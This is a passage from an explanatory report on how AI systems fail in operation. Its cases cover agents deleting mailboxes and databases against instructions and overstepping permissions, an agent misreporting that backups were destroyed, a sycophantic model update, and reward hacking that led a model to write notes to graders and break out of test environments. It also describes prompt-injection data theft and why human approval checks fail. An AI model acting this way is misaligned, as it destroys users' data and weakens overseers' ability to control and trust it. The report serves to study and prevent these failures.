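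To the researchers' knowledge, no administrator setting or change in user behaviour would have prevented the EchoLeak attack (Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*). Microsoft could patch some conventional gaps, such as a link format that the filter missed, but Copilot still read outsiders' mail alongside confidential files after the patches. Reddy and Gujral recommend strictly separating the two, and mention reports that Microsoft now lets customers keep outside messages away from Copilot in some settings. Copilot may then miss information that the user needs.

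Researchers demonstrated a similar theft against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent while it was connected to a Gmail account, and OpenAI fixed the problem in August 2025. The data would have left from the service's machines, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that a company watching only its employees' computers could therefore have missed it.

### Safety that rests on one safeguard

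In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it to do nothing until she agreed. This had worked on a small test mailbox, but her real inbox was so large that the software began compaction, which condenses the earlier conversation to make room for more. Compaction dropped her instruction and the agent started deleting emails, as she explained in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces. It removed hundreds of them, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

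That sentence was the only safeguard against the agent running the delete command. An instruction is a poor sole safeguard because it relies on the model whose errors it is supposed to prevent. If the mail program had required Yue's approval before each deletion, that requirement would still have applied after compaction.

Adding more instructions helps less than it seems to. PocketOS had two sets of rules, one from Cursor and one that its own staff wrote for the project, and Crane complains that both "failed simultaneously". Both were text read by the same model, so whatever made it disregard one could make it disregard the other. Lemkin had warned Replit's agent eleven times in capital letters to leave the code alone during a freeze. The freeze existed only in those messages, and SaaStr says Replit's architecture offered no way to enforce one.

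After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and it produced a list of the rules it had broken. This list is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model generated it in reply to an accusing question, though news readers may take it for a confession.

### Actions that nobody can stop or undo

Yue noticed the deletions while they were happening. Over about two minutes, she typed "Do not do that" and then two orders to stop from her phone, but the agent carried on. She had to run to the computer it was on. Her orders had gone into the same conversation as everything else, so they too worked only if the model followed them. A stop control has to cut off the agent's tools or halt its program directly.

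The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so nobody had time to press such a control. After that, the only remaining protection was the ability to reverse the deletion. Railway kept volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours in case customers changed their minds, but it immediately erased volumes deleted through its programming interface, which other software uses. Abdelwahab explains that Railway built this interface for scripts that engineers write and check in advance, and an agent's improvised command was indistinguishable from such a script.

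PocketOS's backups did not help because Railway kept them in the same volume as the data. The newest copy elsewhere was three months old. Crane restored it, but on Saturday morning customers arrived at rental firms that no longer had their bookings. He spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell him whether it could recover the newer data.

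Abdelwahab reports that Railway eventually recovered the database and that the customer has all its data back. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Apparently no data was permanently lost, but the deletion still disrupted the rental firms' Saturday. Railway keeps disaster backups of customers' data at another site, in case a data centre fails. It has since extended the 48-hour delay to every deletion, including those of backups.

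Lemkin also recovered his data, although the agent had told him that it had destroyed every earlier version of the database. The Stack found that Replit's beginner's guide described a rollback function that covered database changes. Fortune (2025) covered the case as a failure of the agent, but Lemkin's ability to recover the data also depended on checking the agent's claim against another source.

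In a third case, in February 2026, Alexey Grigorev let a coding agent clean up some duplicate cloud resources, and it destroyed the live system behind his online courses, including two and a half years of students' work. Grigorev explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that the agent had loaded an old file listing the live system among the resources it managed, then ran a command that deletes everything on the list. The automatic backups were deleted too. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it after 24 hours.

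In all three cases, the data survived somewhere the owner did not know about or could not reach, and none of the owners had planned for this. People who lose their data permanently may also have less reason to publish a detailed account, so these three recoveries are weak evidence of what usually happens.

### An email assistant with two sets of rights

An invented example shows how much permissions alone can change the damage an AI assistant can cause. A lawyer has 20,000 messages in her mailbox and receives 5,000 a year that need a reply. One assistant can read, send and delete anything. A second assistant, running on the same model, can read only the conversation she has open, about ten messages. It can draft replies, but she must send them herself, and it cannot load anything from the web.

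| What goes wrong | Full mailbox rights | Drafts only |
|---|---|---|
| An email contains an instruction to send out confidential material | The assistant can search 20,000 messages and send what it finds | It can copy from ten messages into a draft, which goes nowhere unless she sends it |
| An outsider tries to take over her accounts | It can forward password-reset emails and delete the evidence | It never sees those emails |
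| It misreads a request to tidy up | It can empty the mailbox | It cannot delete anything |
| It writes a bad reply | The reply goes out in her name | She can correct it |

Suppose that one incoming message in 1,000, or five a year, carries a planted instruction that works on the model, whatever rights the model has. If it has full rights, all five take effect, and the first could expose the entire mailbox. If it can only write drafts and the lawyer overlooks one bad draft in ten, a leak happens about once every two years and exposes at most ten messages.

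Checking 5,000 drafts a year at 30 seconds each takes her about 42 hours. If she starts sending drafts unread, the leaks would rise towards five a year again, but each would still expose only ten messages, because the limit on what the assistant can read applies whether or not she checks the drafts.

### What narrower access costs

People who sell or use agents object, with some justification, that broad access makes them useful. The lawyer's restricted assistant, for example, cannot find a contract from last year. According to The Record, the NCSC discussed a proposed defence whose author accepted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". The agency advises, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

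Many restrictions cost much less than this, though the available figures come from single cases. Grigorev had put two projects on shared infrastructure to save $5 to $10 a month, although the agent had suggested keeping them apart. Getting faster help after the deletion added about 10% to his cloud bill. An automatic job now restores his latest backup every night and checks that it works, which takes 20 to 30 minutes of machine time. He also reads every planned change and runs the commands himself, which is probably the biggest drawback because it gives up much of the agent's speed.

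Keeping a separate database for testing creates extra work. Replit now gives each app a development database and a live one, and says in its documentation that the agent cannot modify the live one. But the agent's changes to the structure of the development database still reach the live database when the customer publishes the app. Removing a column, for example, can break code that still uses it, and Replit warns that some updates require taking the app offline for a while. For short tasks, the database company Prisma suggests giving the agent a temporary database that it can damage without consequence.

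Making deletion reversible hardly limits what an agent can do. It can still delete a volume, but the host keeps the data for two more days. Replit periodically saves the project, the conversation and connected databases so that users can go back (Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*). The objection about usefulness is therefore weak against undo periods. It is stronger against limits on what an agent may read or send, but those are the limits that protect against theft, since an undo period cannot retrieve a confidential file after a stranger has received it.

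## How do settings, passwords and defaults expose AI systems?

One wrong setting can expose a well-designed system's data to strangers. Network settings determine whether outside computers can connect to a machine, and access settings determine what each user can get from it. In an IBM survey, 92% of the companies that had suffered an AI-related incident had inadequate access controls (Joos, 2026, *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*). This figure would be more informative alongside the share of companies without an incident that also had inadequate controls.

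Researchers found such errors at DeepSeek, Paradox.ai and Moltbook in 2025 and early 2026. Their accounts prove that strangers could have read the data, but not that anyone with bad intentions did.

### DeepSeek's open database

In January 2025, as the Chinese company DeepSeek was attracting worldwide attention with its R1 model, the security firm Wiz checked which of DeepSeek's machines were reachable from the internet. Within minutes, it found a database that required no password. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' chats, details of internal systems, and API keys (the credentials programs use to call a service). An outsider could also have taken full control of the database.

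Most of the roughly 30 web addresses that Wiz found looked harmless. The database was reachable at two of them, through ports (numbered entrances for different services) that ordinary websites do not use. One of the two addresses began with "dev", a common label for a development machine. Outsiders cannot tell who at DeepSeek opened the database or why. The error was easy for staff to overlook, because an open database works just as well for them as a locked one. A scan of every port from outside the company's network would have revealed it.

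DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it, but the length of the exposure is unknown. The oldest log entries dated from 6 January, but the database may have become public later, or earlier if DeepSeek had deleted older entries. Wiz chose not to run more intrusive queries, so it did not learn whether an attacker could also have copied passwords and files from the server. CPO Magazine's *DeepSeek Database Leak Exposes Chat History, Sensitive Company Information* reports no clear sign of abuse but considers it quite possible that others found the database before Wiz. Only DeepSeek's connection records could show whether anyone did.

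### McHire's forgotten test account

McHire is a recruitment site used by 90% of McDonald's franchisees. Its chatbot, built by Paradox.ai, collects applicants' contact details and the shifts they want. At the end of June 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry logged in through a page meant for Paradox.ai's staff by using "123456" as both user name and password, as they recount in *Would you like an IDOR with that?* on ian.sh.

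The account controlled only a test restaurant with no real applicants. But McHire numbered every chat, and when the researchers requested one with a slightly lower number than their own test application, they received a real applicant's name and contact details. The program never checked whether the account had a right to that record, a coding flaw that Paradox.ai fixed with a patch. The password was a configuration weakness, and leaving an unused account open for years was an operational one.

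Carroll and Curry say more than 64 million applicants were affected. That figure matches the count of chat records, as their own test application was numbered about 64,185,742. Paradox.ai replies in its *Responsible Security Update* (2025) that most of the records were not tied to a candidate and held no personal information. The researchers downloaded seven records, five of which contained names, e-mail addresses and phone numbers. The number of people whose details were accessible is therefore uncertain, but probably well below 64 million.

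Nobody had logged into the test account since 2019, so the password may have worked for about six years. Applicants' data may have been exposed for less time, depending on when the faulty lookup was put into use. The password stopped working an hour and 45 minutes after the researchers' first message, and Paradox.ai confirmed the next evening that it had fixed both problems.

Paradox.ai says its records show that no other outsider used the test account. That is fairly good evidence about that account, but the company's statement does not cover people using other accounts. According to Carroll and Curry, anyone with a McHire account and access to an inbox could have exploited the faulty lookup.

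Paradox.ai had tightened its password rules after creating the account but never applied them to the old password. Its penetration tests, which are authorized attempts to break into a system, missed the problem, as did two security audits that the company passed in 2019. Paradox.ai told Krebs on Security (2025) that at the time it did not hold contractors to its internal standards. A list of accounts unused for a year would have included this one.

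The company had other weak passwords besides the test account's. Krebs on Security found that malware had stolen hundreds of passwords from a Paradox.ai developer's device in June 2025, many of them slight variations on one another. The developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password for the accounts of several large customers. Paradox.ai says few of the stolen passwords still worked.

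### Moltbook's missing access rule

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and exchange messages. It opened on 28 January 2026, according to an incident listing on uinat.pages.dev. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said he "didn't write one line of code" for it and left the programming to AI, SecurityBrief Asia reports.

Three days later, Wiz found a database key in the code that Moltbook sends to every visitor's browser (Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*). Supabase, the company that hosts the database, designs such keys to be public and relies on row-level security, rules that limit which records each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules, so the public key gave anyone access to the whole database.

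Moltbook's exposed database contained 1.5 million tokens, each giving control of an agent's account, although only about 17,000 people owned those agents. It also contained 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. In some of the conversations, agents had shared keys for OpenAI's services, so Moltbook's error also exposed accounts at an unrelated company. Strangers could also edit posts, and because thousands of agents read them, an edited post could have carried a prompt injection to many agents at once.

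Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook made its last fix at 01:00 the next day. The first fix protected only some tables. Wiz then found that it could still change posts and, after Moltbook blocked that, found more tables it could read. If the launch date is right, the exposure lasted about four days at most.

Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had independently found the same weakness. 404 Media was the first to report it publicly, in *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*. According to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents*, 404 Media confirmed the exposure and demonstrated a takeover with O'Reilly's permission. Two separate discoveries within days suggest that a criminal could have found the weakness too, but they aren't evidence that one did.

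The rules were never there, so nobody had to make a bad change for this to happen. The site worked normally without them. Someone with no account who requested the table of agents should have received nothing or an error, but Moltbook returned the tokens.

### Model servers that ask for no login

Ollama is a free program for running language models on one's own computer. It requires no login, which is reasonable because by default it accepts connections only from the same machine. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* explains that changing this one setting opens it to the internet. Strangers can then use the models, copy them and load models of their own. If a model searches a company's documents, anyone who can question it may get it to quote those documents.

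 Anyone who can question a model that searches a company's documents may get it to quote them.

An administrator can expose a server without knowing it. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) points to Ollama's own example for Docker, a widely used tool for packaging and running programs. The example makes Ollama reachable from other machines by default, and Docker routes the traffic around ufw, a common Linux firewall. An administrator who copies the example and switches on the firewall may wrongly believe that the server is closed. Requesting the server's list of models from another network, such as a phone's mobile connection, would reveal the mistake.

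The newest count, reported by Cornelißen, comes from the security firm Rapid7. On 10 November 2026, Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers and read their lists of installed models without sending the models any requests. On 4,209 of the servers (54.8%), the lists contained signs that strangers had accessed the server, such as models loaded from unfamiliar addresses. Some of these entries dated from June, so the servers' owners had apparently overlooked them for five months.

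These signs are stronger evidence than an open port. On 55 servers, the entries contained paths to files such as password lists, which shows what intruders wanted but not whether they got it. A clean list doesn't rule out an intrusion, because an intruder can delete entries. Also, 79% of the servers listed a model that runs on Ollama's paid cloud service. Strangers could use that model at the owner's expense if the server was signed in, but Rapid7 did not test how many servers were signed in.

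Other counts differ widely because they measure different things. SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted every Ollama address they saw over 293 days, and 36% of these appeared only once. For *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (2026), insecurestack searched an existing index of internet-connected machines. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) also sent test questions to the servers it found. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) covered language-model services in general.

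| Count | Period | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid7, reported by Cornelißen | 10 November 2026 | Open Ollama servers | 7,675 |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Ollama servers in a search index | About 25,000 |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days | All Ollama addresses seen | 175,108, with a lasting core of 23,000 |
| Censys | September 2025 | Public Ollama servers | 10,600, of which 1,500 answered a question |
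| *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* | Published May 2025 | Public language-model services | 320,102 |

The fall from 175,108 to 7,675 therefore does not mean that owners have closed their servers. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) points out that an open port does not confirm that a model is behind it. Some apparent servers are decoys that researchers set up to watch intruders.

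Censys used one method to count internet-facing systems running 44 AI products, so its figures are better evidence of a trend than counts made by different methods. It found about 164,000 systems in October 2025 and nearly 268,000 in July 2026, a rise of 63% (Sabin (2026), in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*). They included more than 54,000 control panels for OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's e-mails. Sabin notes that the count does not establish how many of the systems an attacker could exploit.

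### Why stolen model access has a resale value

LLMjacking means using someone else's access to a language model without permission. The thief may steal a key to a commercial model or connect to an open server. The owner pays for the use, either through the model company's bill or through electricity and hardware.

Stolen access is easy to sell because the thief has almost no costs and can undercut the official price. In a hypothetical case, a thief uses a stolen key to resell $1,000 worth of model use a day at half price. The thief earns $500 a day, and an owner who first checks the bill after 30 days owes $30,000. A spending limit of $50 a day would have reduced the loss to $1,500.

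*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes a "relay market" that uses stolen keys and accounts registered in bulk to resell access to American models at a steep discount. HackingPassion, a site that sells hacking courses, reports a 50% discount on access to hijacked servers. That figure needs better support, because the site also wrongly states that Ollama's default settings expose the server.

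Attackers also want to use exposed AI models themselves. The security firm Sysdig documented an attacker who found an open Ollama server in June 2026, confirmed that it worked and connected an attack tool to it, without needing a software flaw. According to Sysdig, such servers appeal to attackers because nobody meters their use or ties it to a customer. In October, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reported that attackers had built an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

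To measure how quickly intruders arrive, Lenhard's team put 14 decoy servers online in late October 2026. The first malicious request came within five hours. Over four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses, but only about 6% of the addresses sent a request for a model to generate anything. Roughly three-quarters of the requests just gathered information, such as which models were available. An open server is therefore likely to attract strangers within hours, although most may never use its models.

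Some programs, such as LiteLLM, hold many keys at once. LiteLLM passes a company's requests to several model providers, so a break-in exposes the company's keys for all of them. Censys (2026) found that the number of LiteLLM systems exposed to the internet nearly doubled in nine months. Keys can also leak from suppliers. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists the loss of users' API keys at Railway and OpenCode among the events of November 2026, along with a breach at Fireworks that affected Cursor, Notion and Uber.

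### Randomness settings and agent logs

MITRE's *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML Technology* includes insecure values for inference parameters, the settings that control how a model produces its output, alongside familiar problems such as missing authorisation. It is part of CWE, the public list of general types of weakness.

One such parameter is temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. If an option has probability p at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the retailer's agent chooses the correct lookup 99% of the time and a lookup of every customer's record 1% of the time. The probability of the wrong choice rises to about 9% at a temperature of 2 and falls to about 0.01% at 0.5.

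Lowering the temperature does not make an agent safe, however, because if a planted instruction makes the wrong lookup the more probable choice, the agent will choose it more consistently. Testing at the temperature used in live service would at least show how often the agent makes mistakes on ordinary requests.

Developers and investigators need logs of what an agent does, but these logs can expose passwords. An agent that opens a file containing a password may copy the password into its log. Anyone who can read the log can then use the password, including support staff or contractors who have no access to the original file.

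DeepSeek's logs held API keys in plain text, so one open database exposed credentials for other systems. Many API keys begin with a fixed series of characters, as Moltbook's did, so a program can find them and remove them before the log is stored, while keeping the record of what the agent did. If a log containing a key has already been exposed, the key's owner also has to cancel it, because deleting the entry doesn't remove existing copies.

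## What goes wrong when AI systems are trained, changed and supervised?

Most weaknesses in how AI systems are trained, changed and supervised are operational. Developers keep retraining models, editing system prompts and adding training tasks after launch, and any of these changes can make a system that passed its tests behave badly. Companies rely on staff to catch bad changes before release and on users to catch the system's bad actions afterwards, but both often approve what they should have stopped.

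### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

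The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways to use customers' feedback, memory and fresher data. One changed the model's reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more high-scoring ones. OpenAI added a score based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to an accurate one. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

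Changes to a model can each pass a test on their own but fail it when combined. Suppose a model flatters users in 4% of its answers, and its developer rejects any change that takes the rate above 8%. Three changes each add three percentage points. Each passes at 7% when tested alone, but the model with all three flatters users in 13% of its answers. Only a test that measured flattery in the combined model would reveal this.

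OpenAI tested the combined model, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. The results were generally good, both in automated evaluations of subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version. OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model on the same signal. A model that had learned to please people would therefore do well in the A/B test because of that fault.

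Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, mainly in its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these doubts against the favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

That decision was harder than it looks in hindsight, since testers may have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. The missing test is a clearer weakness, because OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were also studying related problems, but nobody had made that work part of the release process.

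The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it edited the system prompt, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

### Unreviewed instructions in Grok

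An edit to a system prompt takes effect without retraining. That helped OpenAI limit the damage quickly, but it also means one person can change a chatbot's behaviour for everyone within minutes. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers users on the social network X. Changes to its instructions caused at least three public failures in 2025.

In February, Grok briefly censored sources that discussed Musk and Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that Grok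 began to bring up theories about a "white genocide" in South Africa.

xAI did have a review process for prompt changes. Its statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, says that someone "circumvented" it. The process was therefore a rule that staff could follow or ignore, and nothing in the system prevented an unreviewed prompt from going live. After the May incident xAI promised checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review, and it began to publish Grok's prompts. Publication helps outsiders to notice a bad change, but only after it has taken effect.

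The July failure was different because xAI itself installed the faulty update. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, the company changed code that fed into Grok. This restored old instructions that xAI had stopped using but had not deleted, much as Knight Capital had left its abandoned trading function in place. Grok then published antisemitic posts. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update stayed live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. the next day. xAI says it noticed the problem that morning, so Grok kept running for at least three hours after staff knew something was wrong.

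To find the cause, xAI's engineers removed parts of Grok's instructions and compared the results, a method called ablation. Willison (2025) quotes the three passages they identified. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. With these instructions, Grok matched the hate speech in threads that contained it.

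These tests are good evidence that the instructions triggered the posts, but training may also have contributed, since another model might have refused to write them under the same instructions. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, concludes that Grok's training probably played a part. She also reports that, days before the incident, xAI had added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. A reviewer could have approved that line without knowing that the old instructions were about to return.

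### Training tasks that arrived faster than anyone could check them

At Anthropic, the problem was the volume of training material. A training environment is a task with an automatic grader, and a model trained on it learns to do whatever earns a high score. If the grader has a loophole, the model may learn to exploit it instead of doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking.

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training of its model Mythos Preview (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Staff had noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to its answers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic resumed training from a copy saved before the model learned these habits, and corrected the training environments.

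By then Anthropic had an automated system that examined every environment before and during training. Whenever it flagged one, a person had to decide whether the flag was right. In the spring, staff produced environments faster than the company could vet them, and faulty ones accumulated.

Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose a company builds 100 environments a week, its software flags ten for review, and its reviewers can examine eight. The backlog grows by two a week. If the company doubles its output without adding reviewers, the backlog grows by 12 a week, even though nobody has relaxed the rules or become less careful.

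Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained some models on their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Developers read this reasoning for signs that a model is cheating. If training rewards or penalises the reasoning itself, a model that writes down its plan to cheat may score worse than one that cheats without mentioning it, so training can remove the evidence of cheating without stopping it. Anthropic traced the accident to several misconfigurations in the software that runs its environments, where untidy code had built up over time.

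In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software, set a common specification for environments and rewards, and required staff to re-certify every repaired environment before using it again. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings.

Some faulty environments stayed in training because human reviewers dismissed the system's flags as false alarms. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but flags for rare faults are often wrong, and reviewers may get used to that. Suppose 20 of 1,000 environments are faulty, and a monitor flags 90% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. It will produce 18 correct flags and 98 false ones. A reviewer who dismissed every flag would be right about five times in six, but would leave 18 flagged environments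 in use that were faulty.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments with loopholes to find out what such faults can do. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The model had misbehaved less before this training, so the training very probably caused the difference. But the experiment used only faulty environments, whereas they are a minority in Anthropic's normal training. Anthropic suspects that its remaining faulty environments contributed to its models' unauthorised break-ins during cyber evaluations, but has not established this.

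### Automation bias

Anthropic's reviewers wrongly overruled a machine, but people also make the opposite mistake and accept a machine's wrong answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Researchers first described this bias in aviation.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent test on safety work. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI model was being deceptive or an agent's plan was unsafe. Some people worked alone, while others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, each with a short justification. The researchers took the most common answer among three people as the human verdict and compared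 it with Sonnet's own answer.

Converted to a set of 1,000 questions, their percentages give the following numbers of correct human verdicts.

| Questions | People alone | People with Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 653 that Sonnet answered correctly | 498 | 546 |
| 347 that Sonnet answered wrongly | 127 | 71 |
| All 1,000 | 625 | 617 |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people with suggestions corrected only 20.6% of the model's errors, against 36.7% for people working alone. This drop matters more than the overall figure because a supervisor is there to correct such errors. A second method, in which Google's Gemini divided up the task and filled in the parts it was confident about, raised overall accuracy slightly but reduced corrections from 36.2% to 21.8%. On detailed plans for unsafe actions by an agent, people working alone were right 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2%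 and 84.9% for people with the two kinds of help.

The researchers listed Sonnet's candidates in random order and hid its ranking, so people did not make these errors simply by picking the first option. On one set of questions about deception, when Sonnet's top-ranked candidate was wrong and another was right, people who chose from the list still picked the right one only 11% of the time.

Shi and colleagues describe their comparison as observational, so differences between the groups could account for some of the effect. Experiments that control the advice provide stronger evidence of cause. In one, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that with a wrong suggestion,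 accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

Supervisors can also fail to notice that a system has become worse. In a randomised study published in November 2026, researchers gave 48 physicians an AI system for classifying heart sounds and lowered its accuracy in steps from 90% to zero. The physicians' own accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58% (Neely, 2026, *A human in the loop is not a control*). Only 12.5% mentioned the deterioration unprompted, and 37.5% did so when asked directly. Some physicians had to form their own opinion before seeing the system's answer, a commonly proposed remedy. In the final stage, their accuracy was 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the system's answer first. The study was small, covered one skill in a laboratory, and used a far more abrupt failure than most physicians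 would meet in practice.

Wrong advice also makes people less willing to admit uncertainty. Across the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with access to mostly wrong AI advice almost stopped answering "I don't know" and became more confident. A company that expects its reviewers to pass doubtful cases to a specialist depends on the reviewers noticing when they are unsure.

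The size of the effect varies widely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) recorded automation bias in 9.0% of cases among the general public but 3.9% among cadets at the US military academy at West Point. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help and the notes of those who did not. This is good evidence that the physicians were not simply copying the chatbot, but it does not show what they would do if its assessment were wrong.

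The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI system's errors when a correction took extra work. A screen that lets users accept a suggestion with one click but requires a written explanation to reject it probably makes automation bias worse.

### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Most requests are harmless, so people get used to agreeing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it approval fatigue when people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". It reported that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission requests.

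The newest approval rate is 97%, from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). A careful person would also approve almost everything if almost everything were safe, so this rate alone does not prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. They seem to read plans more critically than single commands, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

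A better test is to insert a request that nobody should approve. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company and told them it was evaluating them, but not on what. In each session, it replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

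Anthropic was using these results to promote the automated reviewer, and the testers worked in a test environment where none of their own projects were at risk. People may take more care with their company's live database. In ordinary use, however, many people have stopped reviewing commands altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had told the agent to go ahead without asking, a setting nicknamed "YOLO". In 31, the agent's request for approval didn't give the user enough information to make a sensible decision. For example, a user who approves a command to run a setup script approves everything in the script, but the request doesn't show its contents.

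Fewer approval requests do not necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action. Another first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for reading private data, spending, sending and deleting.

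The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but the group that wrote them blocked a smaller share of the unwanted actions, by 20 percentage points. Most had chosen "ask", which left the decision for later, and then said yes. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. Fatigue cannot fully explain the lower share, because this group had fewer requests to review. People who had already set rules may have felt protected by them, but Yan compared whole designs and so cannot isolate the reason.

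A company can make supervision worse by sending a reviewer too many actions to check. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safety system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. If the reviewer has an hour a day, the first system allows 12 minutes for each action and the second about seven seconds. A dangerous action is more likely to get past the second system, even though that system looks stricter.

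Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that companies leave almost all oversight to users but give them few means to do it. They also argue that long use of automation erodes the skills that supervisors need. The evidence about permission requests supports the first criticism. Someone who sees only the text of a command often cannot judge its effects, however attentive they are.

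### Meta's agent and the advice nobody checked

In March 2026, a Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer used an AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's permission. The employee followed its advice, which nobody had checked, and large amounts of company and user data became accessible for more than two hours to engineers who had no right to see them. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, which draws on reporting by The Information, says Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level.

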